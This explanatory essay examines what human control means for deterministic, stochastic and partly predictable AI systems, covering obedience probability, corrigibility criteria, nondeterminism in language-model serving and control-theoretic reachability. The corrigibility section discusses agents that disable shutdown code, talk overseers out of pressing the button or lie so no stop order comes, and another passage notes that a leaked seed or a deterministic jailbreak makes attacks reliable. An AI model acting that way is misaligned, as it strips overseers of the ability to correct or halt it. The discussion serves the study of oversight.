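# What human control means for deterministic, stochastic and partly predictable AI systems

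## What control and predictability mean

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of people to direct, halt or change an AI system. Lawmakers, standards bodies and researchers all call for it, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarises the European Union's AI Act as requiring that people can watch a system for anomalies, interpret its outputs, intervene, and reverse or override those outputs. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in *The Oversight Game* (2025), defines control as the ability to oversee a system and "adjust or halt its behavior" when it acts in unwanted ways.

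Users also differ in what they mean by control. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, compared 698 discussion threads from two Reddit communities that formed around AI agents early that year. Members of the first install and run agents themselves, and they discussed control in terms of permissions, execution limits and ways to undo damage. Members of the second discuss a social network on which agents post, and they worried about who is responsible for what an agent writes and whether anyone should trust it. The difference in subject is clear, but the paper's exact percentages deserve little weight because the topic model had only three topics and a single analyst labelled them.

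Using "control" and "predictability" loosely starts to matter when people draw conclusions from it. They may mistakenly infer that a system is out of control just because nobody can predict it, or that it is under control just because it has an off switch.

### Four senses of control

Some people who ask for control mainly want to foresee what a system will do. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that the key question about a failure is whether anyone could have anticipated it, and that explaining it afterwards is secondary. The international standard for AI vocabulary, as quoted by the company Holistic AI, defines predictability as a property that enables "reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output". Predictability is useful, but it is strange to call it control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the sunrise,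 which people can predict without controlling it.

Chin and colleagues define control as steering, or the ability to set attainable goals that are not foregone conclusions and then reliably achieve them. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. Winning a lottery doesn't count as control either, because the win comes from luck alone. They leave open how reliable is reliable enough, since that depends on the context. Engineers might accept some equipment that works 95% of the time within its operating conditions, but that rate would be far too low for a reactor's emergency shutdown.

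The ability to stop a machine is a narrower form of control than the ability to steer it. A person who can halt a machine may be unable to make it do anything else, and the machine can still leave that person worse off even if it halts on command. The forum essay *Corrigibility, Much more detail than anyone wants to Read* describes a system that releases a swarm of world-consuming nanobots and then shuts down. The off switch works, but it doesn't stop the nanobots.

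Correcting a system means changing it so that it behaves differently in future. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) places correction and stopping in separate layers of human oversight. In the real-time layer, a radiologist fixes an error in one patient's AI-generated report. In the systemic layer, a designer monitors the model over many cases, sees that its performance has drifted, and eventually retrains it. The radiologist may be unable to retrain the model, and the designer may see the data weeks too late to help the patient.

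Published definitions often mix these abilities. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, describes control as comparing a system's output with the expected output and taking corrective action when the two differ. This involves some prediction, since someone must have an expected output in mind. The specification requires a controllable system to show its state to a controller and to accept and execute instructions that change that state. Control theorists define controllability much more strictly, as the ability to bring about every outcome in a target set from every starting state. A machine with a working off switch and a status light could meet the ISO/IEC conditions for shutdown but fall far short of the control theorists' definition.

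Oversight means watching and judging a system's behaviour, though people also use the word loosely for control. It gives control only to someone who can also change that behaviour. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, trace the distinction to writing on company boards, where one author defined control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and another defined oversight as monitoring what others do without doing it directly. They give the example of an anomaly detector that alerts a human. The alert prevents nothing unless the human can then intervene.

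Manheim and Homewood also distinguish control from oversight by timing, with control acting before or during operation and oversight covering repairs after the event. Retraining a model because of last month's mistakes would then begin as oversight and end as control over next month's model, and under either label someone has to be able to change the system.

### Policies, instructions and interventions

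The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC (2022) defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals. An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to actions or to probabilities of actions. A thermostat's policy, for example, is to turn on the heat if the room is below 19 degrees. The overseer is the human or group whose instructions the system is supposed to follow.

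Checking the records of what happened after each instruction can lead to a badly wrong conclusion about whether a system follows instructions. Suppose an overseer only says "stop" at closing time, when a timer cuts the machine's power anyway. The records will show that the machine halted after every stop order, even if it cannot receive orders.

An intervention avoids this problem. In causal inference, the notation do(X = x) means setting a variable to a value from outside, rather than observing that it has that value. Here, it would mean giving the stop order at times chosen independently of the timer. A machine that cannot receive the order will keep working, which immediately distinguishes it from one that responds to the order.

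The obedience probability uses this idea. It is the probability that the system does what an instruction says when the overseer gives it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, write H = 0 for a human request to shut down and S = 0 for the system actually shutting down, which makes the obedience probability for shutdown

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)).

They call an agent obedient only when this probability is exactly 1, so a system that shuts down in 99 out of 100 cases does not qualify.

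### Deterministic, stochastic and partly predictable systems

A system is deterministic if its complete state and inputs determine exactly what it does next. A pocket calculator is a good approximation. In a stochastic system, they determine only a probability distribution over what it does next, so two copies in the same state with the same inputs can behave differently.

A partly predictable system can be deterministic or stochastic. A given observer can foresee some features of its behaviour but not others, so partial predictability depends on what the observer knows and can compute, as well as on the system. For example, an ordinary player cannot say which move a strong chess program will make, but can say with great confidence who will win. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) makes the same point about physics, where people predict the outcome of common processes without following individual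 atoms.

Four imaginary agents make the differences easier to understand. Each is working on a task and has an overseer who may tell it to stop.

Agent A is a lookup table that lists one action for each observation the agent can receive. The whole table is public. The agent has no input for a stop order, and no entry in the table halts its work.

Agent B is also deterministic, and it always stops on command. But its ordinary work is so complex that no human can predict what it will do next.

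Agent C has a genuinely random element. When its overseer says "stop", it stops with probability 0.99 and otherwise carries on.

Agent D also stops in 99% of runs, but a pseudorandom generator determines whether it stops. The generator is a program that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so anyone who knows the seed, the program and the inputs can predict what D will do in each run.

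| Agent | Kind of system | What the overseer can foresee | Obedience probability for "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deterministic | Every action, given what A observes | 0 |
| B | Deterministic | That it will stop on command, but little about its work | 1 |
| C | Stochastic | The rate of stopping, but not the result of a given order | 0.99 |
| D | Deterministic, with the seed as part of its state | With the seed, the result of every order; without it, only the rate | 0.99 across seeds; 0 or 1 for any particular run |

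### Foreseeable but unstoppable, and the reverse

The overseer can predict exactly what agent A will do but has no say in it. The table shows how A will respond to anything it observes, including with the action the overseer would most like to prevent. Someone could perhaps cut the power, but that control would come from access to the power supply, and a stop order would still have no effect. The overseer may also be able to correct A without being able to stop it. For example, they might be able to write a new table for tomorrow's run, but today's run would still continue to the end.

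Agent B's overseer, by contrast, cannot predict what the agent will do but can stop it at any moment. Off switches are attractive because they let people stop systems they cannot predict. ISO/IEC similarly note that controllability can be important for systems whose behaviour nobody can fully explain or verify.

B's overseer knows for certain that it will stop, so B is predictable in the one respect that control requires. A person controlling a system needs to know how it will respond to their intervention but, at least when stopping it, not what it would have done if left alone.

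Overseers have more need of predictability when deciding when to stop a system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports an account on which an effective overseer needs causal power over the system, epistemic access to it (enough understanding of what is going on), self-control, and fitting intentions. A's overseer has epistemic access but lacks causal power. B's overseer has enough causal power to stop the system, but may be unable to interpret its actions and so may not know whether to stop it. Stopping it at the first sign of anything odd would lose a lot of good work. B is therefore fully stoppable but only partly under control in the wider sense, and how much that matters depends on whether harm is visible before it is done.

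*On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that unpredictability is much more fundamental than this. It presents a proof that nobody can predict a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. The proof assumes that a person could accurately predict the system's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

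The proof is weaker than it looks, because a person can sometimes predict a decision they couldn't have come up with themselves, for example by running a copy of a deterministic system and reading its output. Even if the proof is right, it shows only that a person can't predict all of the decisions. B's overseer needs to predict just one, the response to a stop order. If B always stops, that response isn't hard to predict, however clever the rest of B is. According to the same work, better-than-random statistical prediction also remains possible.

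That conclusion depends heavily on B always stopping, which is true of the imaginary agent by stipulation. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that programmers can easily make a simple agent shut down at the press of a button. The difficulty arises with agents capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code or talking people out of pressing the button. Whether anyone can build a very capable agent that always stops is a separate question from whether its overseer needs to foresee its work.

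### Three sources of the same 99%

An overseer who records the results of a thousand stop orders to C will find that it ignored about ten. If the orders are independent of each other, the number of failures will fall between 4 and 16 roughly 96% of the time. The overseer can therefore predict the total fairly well, but even with complete knowledge of C can't know in advance whether it will stop at the next order.

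If each run of D uses a fresh seed and the random number generator is good, an outsider has no practical way to tell D from the other agent by their behaviour. But D is not random to someone who knows the seeds, who could predict which of the next thousand runs will include a failed stop order. The figure of 0.99 describes D only for someone who doesn't know the seeds.

If an engineer restarts D with the seed from a failed run and repeats everything else exactly, D will ignore the stop order every time. Repeating the run therefore won't make D stop, but it can help the engineer find the bug. A restarted C gets a new draw and will most likely stop. D's seed also needs to be kept secret, because a person who obtains it could pick a run in which they know the overseer's order will fail. *FlyAI* (2024), a paper about feeding a living fly's responses into a decision program, mentions in passing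 that hackers have sometimes worked out AI systems by determining the seeds of their random generators, though this is weak evidence about how often it happens.

A 99% stop rate can also come from chance in the environment. Suppose a radio link that loses one message in a hundred connects agent B, which always stops on command, to its overseer. B's policy has not changed, and it still stops whenever an order arrives, but the overseer who presses the button gets a stop only 99% of the time. Without looking inside the equipment, they might conclude that they are dealing with C. The solution is a better radio, since retraining B would not reduce the number of lost messages.

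Formal models can also put the chance in the environment. The agent that Soares and colleagues analyse always picks the action that scores best by its own calculation. Only its observations, including whether its programmers press the button, are left to chance. Its policy is deterministic even though nobody can predict how a run will go. The same could happen to agent A. If its observations were rolls of a die, the overseer could use its published table to look up how it reacts to each roll, but not to predict the next roll.

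Statisticians call uncertainty aleatory when it comes from chance that more knowledge would not remove, and epistemic when it comes from the observer's ignorance. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) asked 20 crowdworkers what it means to feel that you can predict an AI system, and identified epistemic, aleatory and "effective" aspects of predictability in their answers. One participant expected a system to become more predictable as they gained experience with it. That is reasonable to expect of a system like B, whose habits an observer might learn. With C, experience improves prediction only until the observer has learned the rate. The same is true of D for an observer without the seed, even though the uncertainty about D is entirely epistemic.

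The word "perceived" belongs in the study's title because people can also be wrong about how predictable a system is. A user who has seen D stop fifty times in a row may feel sure it will stop again, and be wrong. In language models, which usually pick each piece of text by a random draw, chance and ignorance are harder to separate than in these toy agents.

### Corrigibility

The agents discussed so far differ in whether they stop when told to. A capable system could also have considerable influence over whether anyone tells it to stop, and corrigibility covers this too. A corrigible system is disposed to tolerate or assist correction and shutdown by its overseers, without manipulating them. Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as a more neutral target than specifying all of human value: the system should stay open to correction, shutdown or modification if it goes astray.

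Soares and colleagues gave the informal criteria that later work keeps returning to. A corrigible agent must meet at least these four:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. When a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, it tends to fix it, or at the very least to tell the programmers.
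4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates subsystems or modifies itself. Any new agents it creates must be corrigible as well.

The same paper also lists five requirements for the utility function (the numerical score that an agent maximises) in a shutdown problem. Nayebi restates this second list, which is easy to confuse with the informal one.

Agent B shows that the criteria require more than obedience. It stops whenever its overseer gives the order, so its obedience probability is 1 and it does well on the shutdown half of the first criterion. But nothing in its description prevents it from lying to the overseer so that the order never comes. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it, which could shape the conversation so that the person does not ask it to shut down. An obedience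 probability would not detect this, because do(H = 0) sets the request from outside and so bypasses anything the chatbot did to prevent it. B might also leave a broken stop button unrepaired and unreported, or build copies of agent A before stopping when ordered.

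## Where the unpredictability of a language-model agent comes from

A language-model agent is a program that sends text to a large language model, reads an action from the reply, carries it out, and adds the result to the text for the next round. The action might be a database query or an edit to a file. Someone who gives the agent the same request twice may see it do two different things, and can't tell from the outside whether the cause was chance or something they didn't know about.

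*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) separates the possible causes of unpredictability by following a request through the agent layer by layer. Its running example is a customer-support agent that handles a refund dispute. The agent can look up the order, escalate the case to a human, ask for clarification or deny the request.

### Token probabilities and sampling

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

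pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case in which each of the refund agent's four actions is a single token. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating 1.35, asking for clarification 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

Chance plays no part up to this point. The model's calculation is a long series of multiplications and additions, and the same operations on the same numbers in the same order always give the same probabilities.

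The randomness comes in when the software picks a token, usually by drawing one according to the probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and starts again. The toy agent will therefore look up the order in about 64% of runs and deny the request in about 2%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises lookups to 87% and cuts denials to 0.1%. Raising it to 2 makes the agent less predictable, with lookups in 45% of runs and denials in 8%.

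The draws normally come from a pseudorandom generator, so a language model that samples its tokens is more like agent D than agent C. Hydari and Iqbal supply code that loads two copies of GPT-2, an early language model, gives both the same seed, and checks that they write the same text. Customers of a commercial service are usually less able to reproduce an output. Some services let them set a seed, but promise only a best effort at repeating it.

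Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, measured how much sampling matters by asking models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was consistent on 79% of general-knowledge questions at a temperature of 0.3, but only 50% at a temperature of 1. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 98% and 94%. The small model's average accuracy barely changed between repetitions, even though many of its individual answers did, so an observer could predict its overall score very well without knowing how it would answer a particular question.

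### Why temperature zero does not give identical outputs

The softmax formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software instead picks the most probable token every time. This removes the random draw, but the same prompt often still gives different text. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation, which states that even at this setting "identical inputs may produce different outputs across API calls".

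The order in which a processor adds numbers can slightly change a model's scores, because the processor rounds the results. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 down to 1000, and does the same after adding the other 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1008 up to 1010. Real processors keep more digits, but the order can still affect the sum.

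*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that it is mostly wrong to attribute the varying order to the unpredictable sequence in which the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work, as people often do. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times gets exactly the same result each time, and the calculations a language model needs to produce text rarely depend on which core finishes first.

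The company blames batching instead. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together. Its low-level routines, called kernels, split up long sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch, which changes the rounding. A user's prompt is therefore rounded differently when the server is busy and the batch is larger. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this can change which one ranks first, and every later token then depends on a different text.

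A system is batch-invariant if one request's output does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. To measure what happens without this property, Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were the same.

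By the definition used here, the ordinary server is deterministic, because its complete inputs include every user's requests, and the same set of requests would give the same outputs. But each user sees only their own request, so for them the server is only partly predictable. The other users' traffic plays the role of agent D's seed, except that nobody chose it and probably nobody recorded it.

Batch invariance slows a model down. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved version of one kernel. The company had made little effort to optimise the code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same approach into SGLang, a program for serving language models.

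The slowdown can be worse when only some users need repeatable output. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test with 11 simultaneous requests, one of which had to be deterministic. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. *LLM-42* proposes checking only the requests that need determinism, which works well when they are rare. But *CoRun* (2026), which describes a rival method that pads batches to a fixed shape, reports that *LLM-42*'s method was slower than even the ordinary batch-invariant kernels when every request had to be deterministic. An overseer who wants all of an agent's runs to be repeatable should expect lower throughput, though the loss depends heavily on the software and is likely to shrink.

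### Where rounding matters most

Rounding does not change most tokens. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) studied the token probabilities, which can shift even when the text stays the same. They tested four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, from Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, on three Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend-910. They batched each test question with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other randomly chosen questions. They ran each configuration 50 times and compared the probabilities of the leading candidate tokens up to the point where the texts first diverged.

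For about 90% of these candidates, the probability varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs. For roughly 1%, the variation reached 5%. The large variations occurred at probabilities from about 0.2 to 0.8, and the variation was negligible near 0 and 1. The models and processors all gave similar results, and so did smaller versions of Google's model. Larger batches increased the variation.

The underlying scores varied by about the same amount everywhere, so softmax must cause the pattern. At a temperature of 1, a small change in a token's score changes its probability, p, by p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.16 when p is 0.2 or 0.8, and only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. It falls gradually as p moves away from 0.5, which may be why the paper's abstract gives the range as 0.1 to 0.9 and its results section as 0.2 to 0.8.

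For an overseer, rounding is unlikely to affect a decision about which the model is nearly certain. If the token that begins a halt has probability 0.999, a busy server will hardly change that, but if the token has probability 0.5, the server's load could determine whether the model chooses it at temperature zero. Fu and colleagues suggest that engineers could estimate a model's sensitivity from the token probabilities in a single run. This would take much less computation than repeating the run many times, but they haven't yet shown that it works. They also tested only one numerical format and only models that fit on one GPU, and larger models spread over several GPUs may vary more.

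### Tools, stored state and updates

An agent can turn a trivial difference in wording into a different action. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents 60,000 times on 500 software-repair tasks. Even at temperature zero, an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks across ten runs with identical settings.

In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a bug, but the next token differed. One run then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, which broke the program. The other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug. The runs split before either had used a tool, so the cause must be in the model's computation or the serving software. For another agent, runs typically first differed at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at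 temperature 0, which is still very early in a long run.

Tools also add variation. The refund agent may find that the order database has changed since yesterday, or that a query has timed out. Its memory may contain a new conversation. Like agent A, which reads rolls of a die, the refund agent may be applying a fixed policy to different observations.

An update to the model can change an agent's behavior without any random draw, because it replaces the policy. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic CHAOS* that a provider can silently put a new version behind the same model name. An overseer who has recorded a thousand responses to stop orders may then find that the records describe a model that is no longer running. OpenAI publishes a "system fingerprint" with its outputs to help customers notice changes.

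### What a repeatable run is good for

Suppose an operator removes all of this variation. The requirements, which follow Hydari and Iqbal's account, go well beyond setting the temperature to zero.

| Part of the agent | What must stay the same for an exact replay |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's weights, the full text it receives and the numerical software |
| Sampling | The temperature, the seed and the sequence of draws |
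| Serving | The batches, unless the kernels are batch-invariant |
| Tools and memory | Recorded tool results, stored memory, clock times and timeouts |
| Model version | A preserved copy of the version that ran |

An overseer with all of this can replay a run that went wrong and look for the cause. Outsiders can also check the operator's account. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) argues that nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it, so an auditor has to verify that the claimed inputs produce the claimed outputs. The paper is mainly about how developers build models, but the same check works on a single run. If an operator blames a wrongly denied refund on a bad database entry, an auditor can feed that entry to the agent and see whether it denies the refund again. Without repeatable arithmetic, a mismatch could mean either that the operator lied or that a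 difference in server load changed the output.

Exact arithmetic also helps during training. Engineers often use one program to train a model and another to run it. The two programs round differently, so the policy being trained differs slightly from the one that produces the text. When researchers at Thinking Machines Lab ignored this difference in a reinforcement learning (training by reward) experiment, the model's reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when they corrected for the difference statistically or made the two computations identical.

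### Repeatable does not mean obedient or predictable

Removing the randomness makes an agent's response consistent, but not necessarily obedient. Suppose that, when an agent receives a stop order, its model gives probability 0.4 to a token that halts the work and 0.6 to one that continues it. With sampling at a temperature of 1, the obedience probability is 0.4. At temperature zero it is 0, because the software always picks the more probable token. If the two probabilities were swapped, temperature zero would raise the obedience probability from 0.6 to 1.

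Lowering the temperature also moves some of the uncertainty from the model's random sampling to the wording of the prompt. Didenko and colleagues report that Evan Miller, who writes on the statistics of model evaluation, has warned that this can happen. If a stop order can be worded in many ways, with probabilities of obedience spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance of those probabilities is 1/12. At temperature zero, each wording either always works or never works, and the variance rises to 1/4. An overseer whose first wording failed would then gain nothing by repeating it.

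Making an agent deterministic doesn't make its behaviour on new inputs easier to predict. An overseer can't run a copy to see what the agent will do tomorrow without tomorrow's inputs, which include the results its tools will return. Testing similar inputs helps only if they lead to similar behaviour, and with language models they may not.

Didenko and colleagues measured this in twenty models. They gave each model short scenarios with two defensible courses of action and recorded how often it chose the option on one side of a cultural divide. Changing the framing of the questions could move a model's score by more than 20% of the scale, although the ranking of the models stayed much the same. The changes included the role the model played and the topic of the scenario, so the effect is more than sensitivity to trivial rewording. In a cleaner example from older work they review, GPT-4 picked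 the option in the same position up to 92% of the time. With a preference that strong, swapping two options will often reverse the answer, even though the question is the same.

### The case against fixing one output

Joshi and colleagues think deterministic output is the wrong goal. They argue that a language model defines a range of possible responses with different probabilities, and that showing an overseer only one of them hides the rest. They distinguish producing exactly the same output, to the last bit, from producing the same frequencies over many runs and from producing outputs that differ in wording but agree in meaning. They would give up the exact match to secure the other two. In their experiments, models that looked perfectly reliable on standard prompts often failed on paraphrases, and some dangerous responses appeared only when the researchers took many samples from varied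 prompts.

An engineer who tests the toy refund agent at temperature zero will see it look up the order every time. If the company then runs it at a temperature of 1, it will deny about 190 of every 10,000 such requests without looking anything up, and the test will have missed all of those denials. Testing at temperature zero can also understate what an agent can do. One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4% of its tasks at a temperature of 1 but only 20.4% at zero, though another did equally well at low and zero temperatures.

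This is a good argument against testing an agent with one run per prompt, especially at a different temperature from the one it will use in practice. It is a much weaker argument against batch-invariant kernels, because they don't change how the agent samples. With them, an engineer can keep the temperature at 1, run the refund agent with thousands of different seeds to estimate how often it denies a request, and then exactly replay the runs in which it did.

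Joshi and colleagues also note that determinism makes an attack reliable. A prompt that gets past a deterministic model's safeguards once will work every time under the same conditions. Defenders can reproduce the attack just as easily, but only after they learn of it.

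## Steering a system to a chosen outcome

An overseer can steer a system without being able to repeat or predict its runs. Sailors and aircraft autopilots, for example, hold a course through unforeseen gusts. Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how this works. Chin and colleagues quote a textbook that defines its objective as making some output behave in a desired way by manipulating some input.

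### What an input can bring about

The reachable set contains the outcomes that some available input can bring about from a given starting state. For a deterministic system that starts in state x₀, it is

R(x₀, t) = {y : some sequence of inputs u(0), …, u(t − 1) leads to outcome y at time t}.

An operator might control a robot on a 10-metre rail by moving it one metre left or right, or leaving it where it is, at each step. If the robot starts at the 4-metre mark, its reachable set after three steps consists of the marks from 1 to 7.

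Controllability requires every target to be reachable from every starting state. The robot is controllable on the whole rail, since ten steps are enough to get from any mark to any other. Now suppose the rail has a ledge at 6 metres that the robot can roll down but not climb. The operator can still steer the robot from 0 to every mark, but can never get it from 8 back to 2, so the system is no longer controllable on the whole rail.

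Agent A is a lookup table with no input for a stop order, so it has only one reachable outcome for any given series of observations. Agent B always stops on command, so a halt is reachable from every state.

These definitions don't work when the system is stochastic. If the robot's wheels slip by a random amount that follows a bell curve, the robot has a tiny chance of ending up almost anywhere, whatever the operator does. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024) points out that noise without an upper limit often makes the ordinary reachable set trivial for this reason. The definitions therefore have to require that some input produces the outcome with at least a stated probability.

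Schmid and Lygeros (2022), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, give an exact version. They fix a target and a probability p, and collect the starting states x from which at least one rule π for choosing inputs satisfies

P(the system enters the target | x, π) ≥ p.

The rule can select each input based on the current state. Schmid and Lygeros also define a stricter set of states, for which the inequality must hold under every possible rule. From those states, the system will probably enter the target whatever the operator does, so the operator is hardly steering it.

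The same calculation works for outcomes that an overseer wants to avoid. Schmid and Lygeros prove that the highest achievable chance of keeping a system out of a region for a whole run is 1 minus the lowest achievable chance of entering it.

Agent C obeys each stop order with probability 0.99, so a halt is reachable with one order if the threshold p is 0.95, but not if it is 0.999. If the overseer has time for a second order, and C makes a fresh random draw for each, the chance that C ignores both is 1 in 10,000, so a halt is reachable at p = 0.999 as well.

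### Feedback and delay

Feedback means choosing each input in the light of what has happened so far. To see how much it can achieve, take a quantity x that should stay at 0 but drifts according to

x(t + 1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t),

where u(t) is the overseer's correction and w(t) is noise. The noise has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each step's noise is independent of the others.

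If the overseer does nothing, the noise accumulates. The variances of independent noises add, so after 100 steps the variance is 100 and the standard deviation is 10. If the overseer instead observes x at every step and sets u(t) = −x(t), the correction cancels the accumulated noise, leaving x(t + 1) = w(t). The standard deviation then stays at 1 for as long as the overseer keeps making these corrections. This doesn't require predicting the noise, because each correction removes only noise that has already occurred.

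If each observation arrives 24 steps late, the overseer can't yet see the effects of the last 24 noise terms, and one more will be added before the correction takes effect. The best possible correction therefore leaves the sum of 25 noise terms, which has a standard deviation of 5. The table also gives the chance that x is between −2 and 2 at step 100, assuming that the noise follows a bell curve.

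| Overseer's correction | Standard deviation at step 100 | Chance that x is between −2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 16% |
| Every step, with current observations | 1 | 95% |
| Every step, with observations 24 steps late | 5 | 31% |

To get the standard deviation down to 5, the overseer has to keep track of the corrections that the old readings don't yet show, and allow for them. Suppose they instead cancel the latest reading at each step, and a single disturbance pushes x up to 1 with no more noise after it. The overseer sees nothing wrong for 24 steps, then receives 25 readings of 1 in a row and subtracts 1 each time, which takes x down to −24. When the negative readings arrive, the overseer will push x even further the other way, whereas x would have stayed at 1 if they had left it alone.

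Corrections planned in advance can move the centre of the distribution, but they don't reduce its spread, because the same noise accumulates around the new centre. *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2024) uses a similar separation to calculate where a system can end up. It works out where the inputs would take the system without noise, then adds a margin for the noise.

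The overseer also needs to be able to make large enough corrections. If they can change x by at most 0.1 per step, the standard deviation of x eventually settles at about 7, even with perfect and immediate observations. *Stochastic reachability of a target tube* (Vinod and Oishi, 2018) uses the same equation and the same limit on the correction, but much weaker noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. In that example, x has to stay within bounds that narrow from ±1 at the start to ±0.6 after one step and about ±0.08 after five. A starting value of 0.9 is within the first bound, but the strongest correction only brings it down to 0.8. It will almost certainly miss the next bound, because reaching it would take a disturbance more than six standard deviations from the average.

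An overseer can steer a system without predicting its noise, but needs timely observations and strong enough corrections. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and list lagging indicators as one way the loop can fail. For example, the designer of a radiology model may not learn that its performance has drifted until weeks later.

Even the best feedback acts only after a disturbance has had its effect. With current observations, x has a 95% chance of being between −2 and 2 at any given step, but only about a 1% chance of staying there for all 100 steps. Leaving the range occasionally may be fine for room temperature, which a heater can correct. If leaving it even once does permanent harm, the overseer needs weaker noise or some way to block the harm before it happens.

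### How many different responses an overseer needs

The drift example needs only one kind of correction, varying only in size. A more complicated system can go wrong in many ways that each need a different response. Ashby (1956) addressed this problem with the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Cybernetics is the study of regulation and communication in machines and living things.

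*The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page on the Principia Cybernetica website, explains the reasoning. If a regulator reacts in the same way to two different disturbances, the results will be different, so at least one of them will be wrong. A regulator that is to block every disturbance completely therefore needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. More precisely,

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

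where V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the regulator's responses, V(E) the variety that remains in the outcomes, and K the amount that passive buffering absorbs. A thick wall that evens out the temperature of a house is an example of buffering.

Variety here is a base-2 logarithm, measured in bits. Eight possible disturbances have 3 bits of variety, because 2³ = 8, and two possible responses have 1 bit. Without buffering, at least 2 bits remain in the outcomes, so an overseer with two responses to eight disturbances can't reduce the number of different outcomes below four.

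In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958), Ashby related the law of requisite variety to Claude Shannon's theorem in information theory about how much error a correction channel can remove. An overseer who learns that something has gone wrong, but not what, lacks the variety needed for control even if they have many controls to choose from.

Stopping a complex system can take far fewer responses than steering it. Ashby's law of requisite variety applies when the same response to different disturbances gives different results. A halt gives the same result whatever the machine was doing, at least for the machine's own activity, so a single off switch can work for every disturbance without breaking the law.

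Chin and colleagues treat requisite variety as one of the conditions for being in control. They interpret it broadly, to include how often someone can intervene, and warn that many small disturbances at once can be overwhelming. A person who has to approve the actions of a hundred agents may know the right response to each problem but not have time to give it.

### Dialogue as a control process

Engineers can write equations for how an aircraft responds to its controls, but no comparable equations exist for how a language model responds to a prompt. Soatto and colleagues applied control theory to language models in 2023. In *GenCtrl* (January 2026), Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues at Apple and two universities say that theories of this kind often rely on impractical assumptions. *GenCtrl* instead treats the model as a black box and estimates from samples what the model can do.

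*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) discusses prompts, parameter edits and interventions on internal activations as inputs to a language model. Cheng and colleagues' method could assess any of these, but they mainly test prompts.

A conversation with an AI model can be modeled as a control process that advances one step with each turn. The starting state is the text that opens the conversation, each message from the user is an input, and the model's reply is the next state. A readout map turns that reply into a measurement. For example, if the user wants a string of seven characters, the readout map can count the characters. The user then gives feedback by telling the model whether the string was too long or too short.

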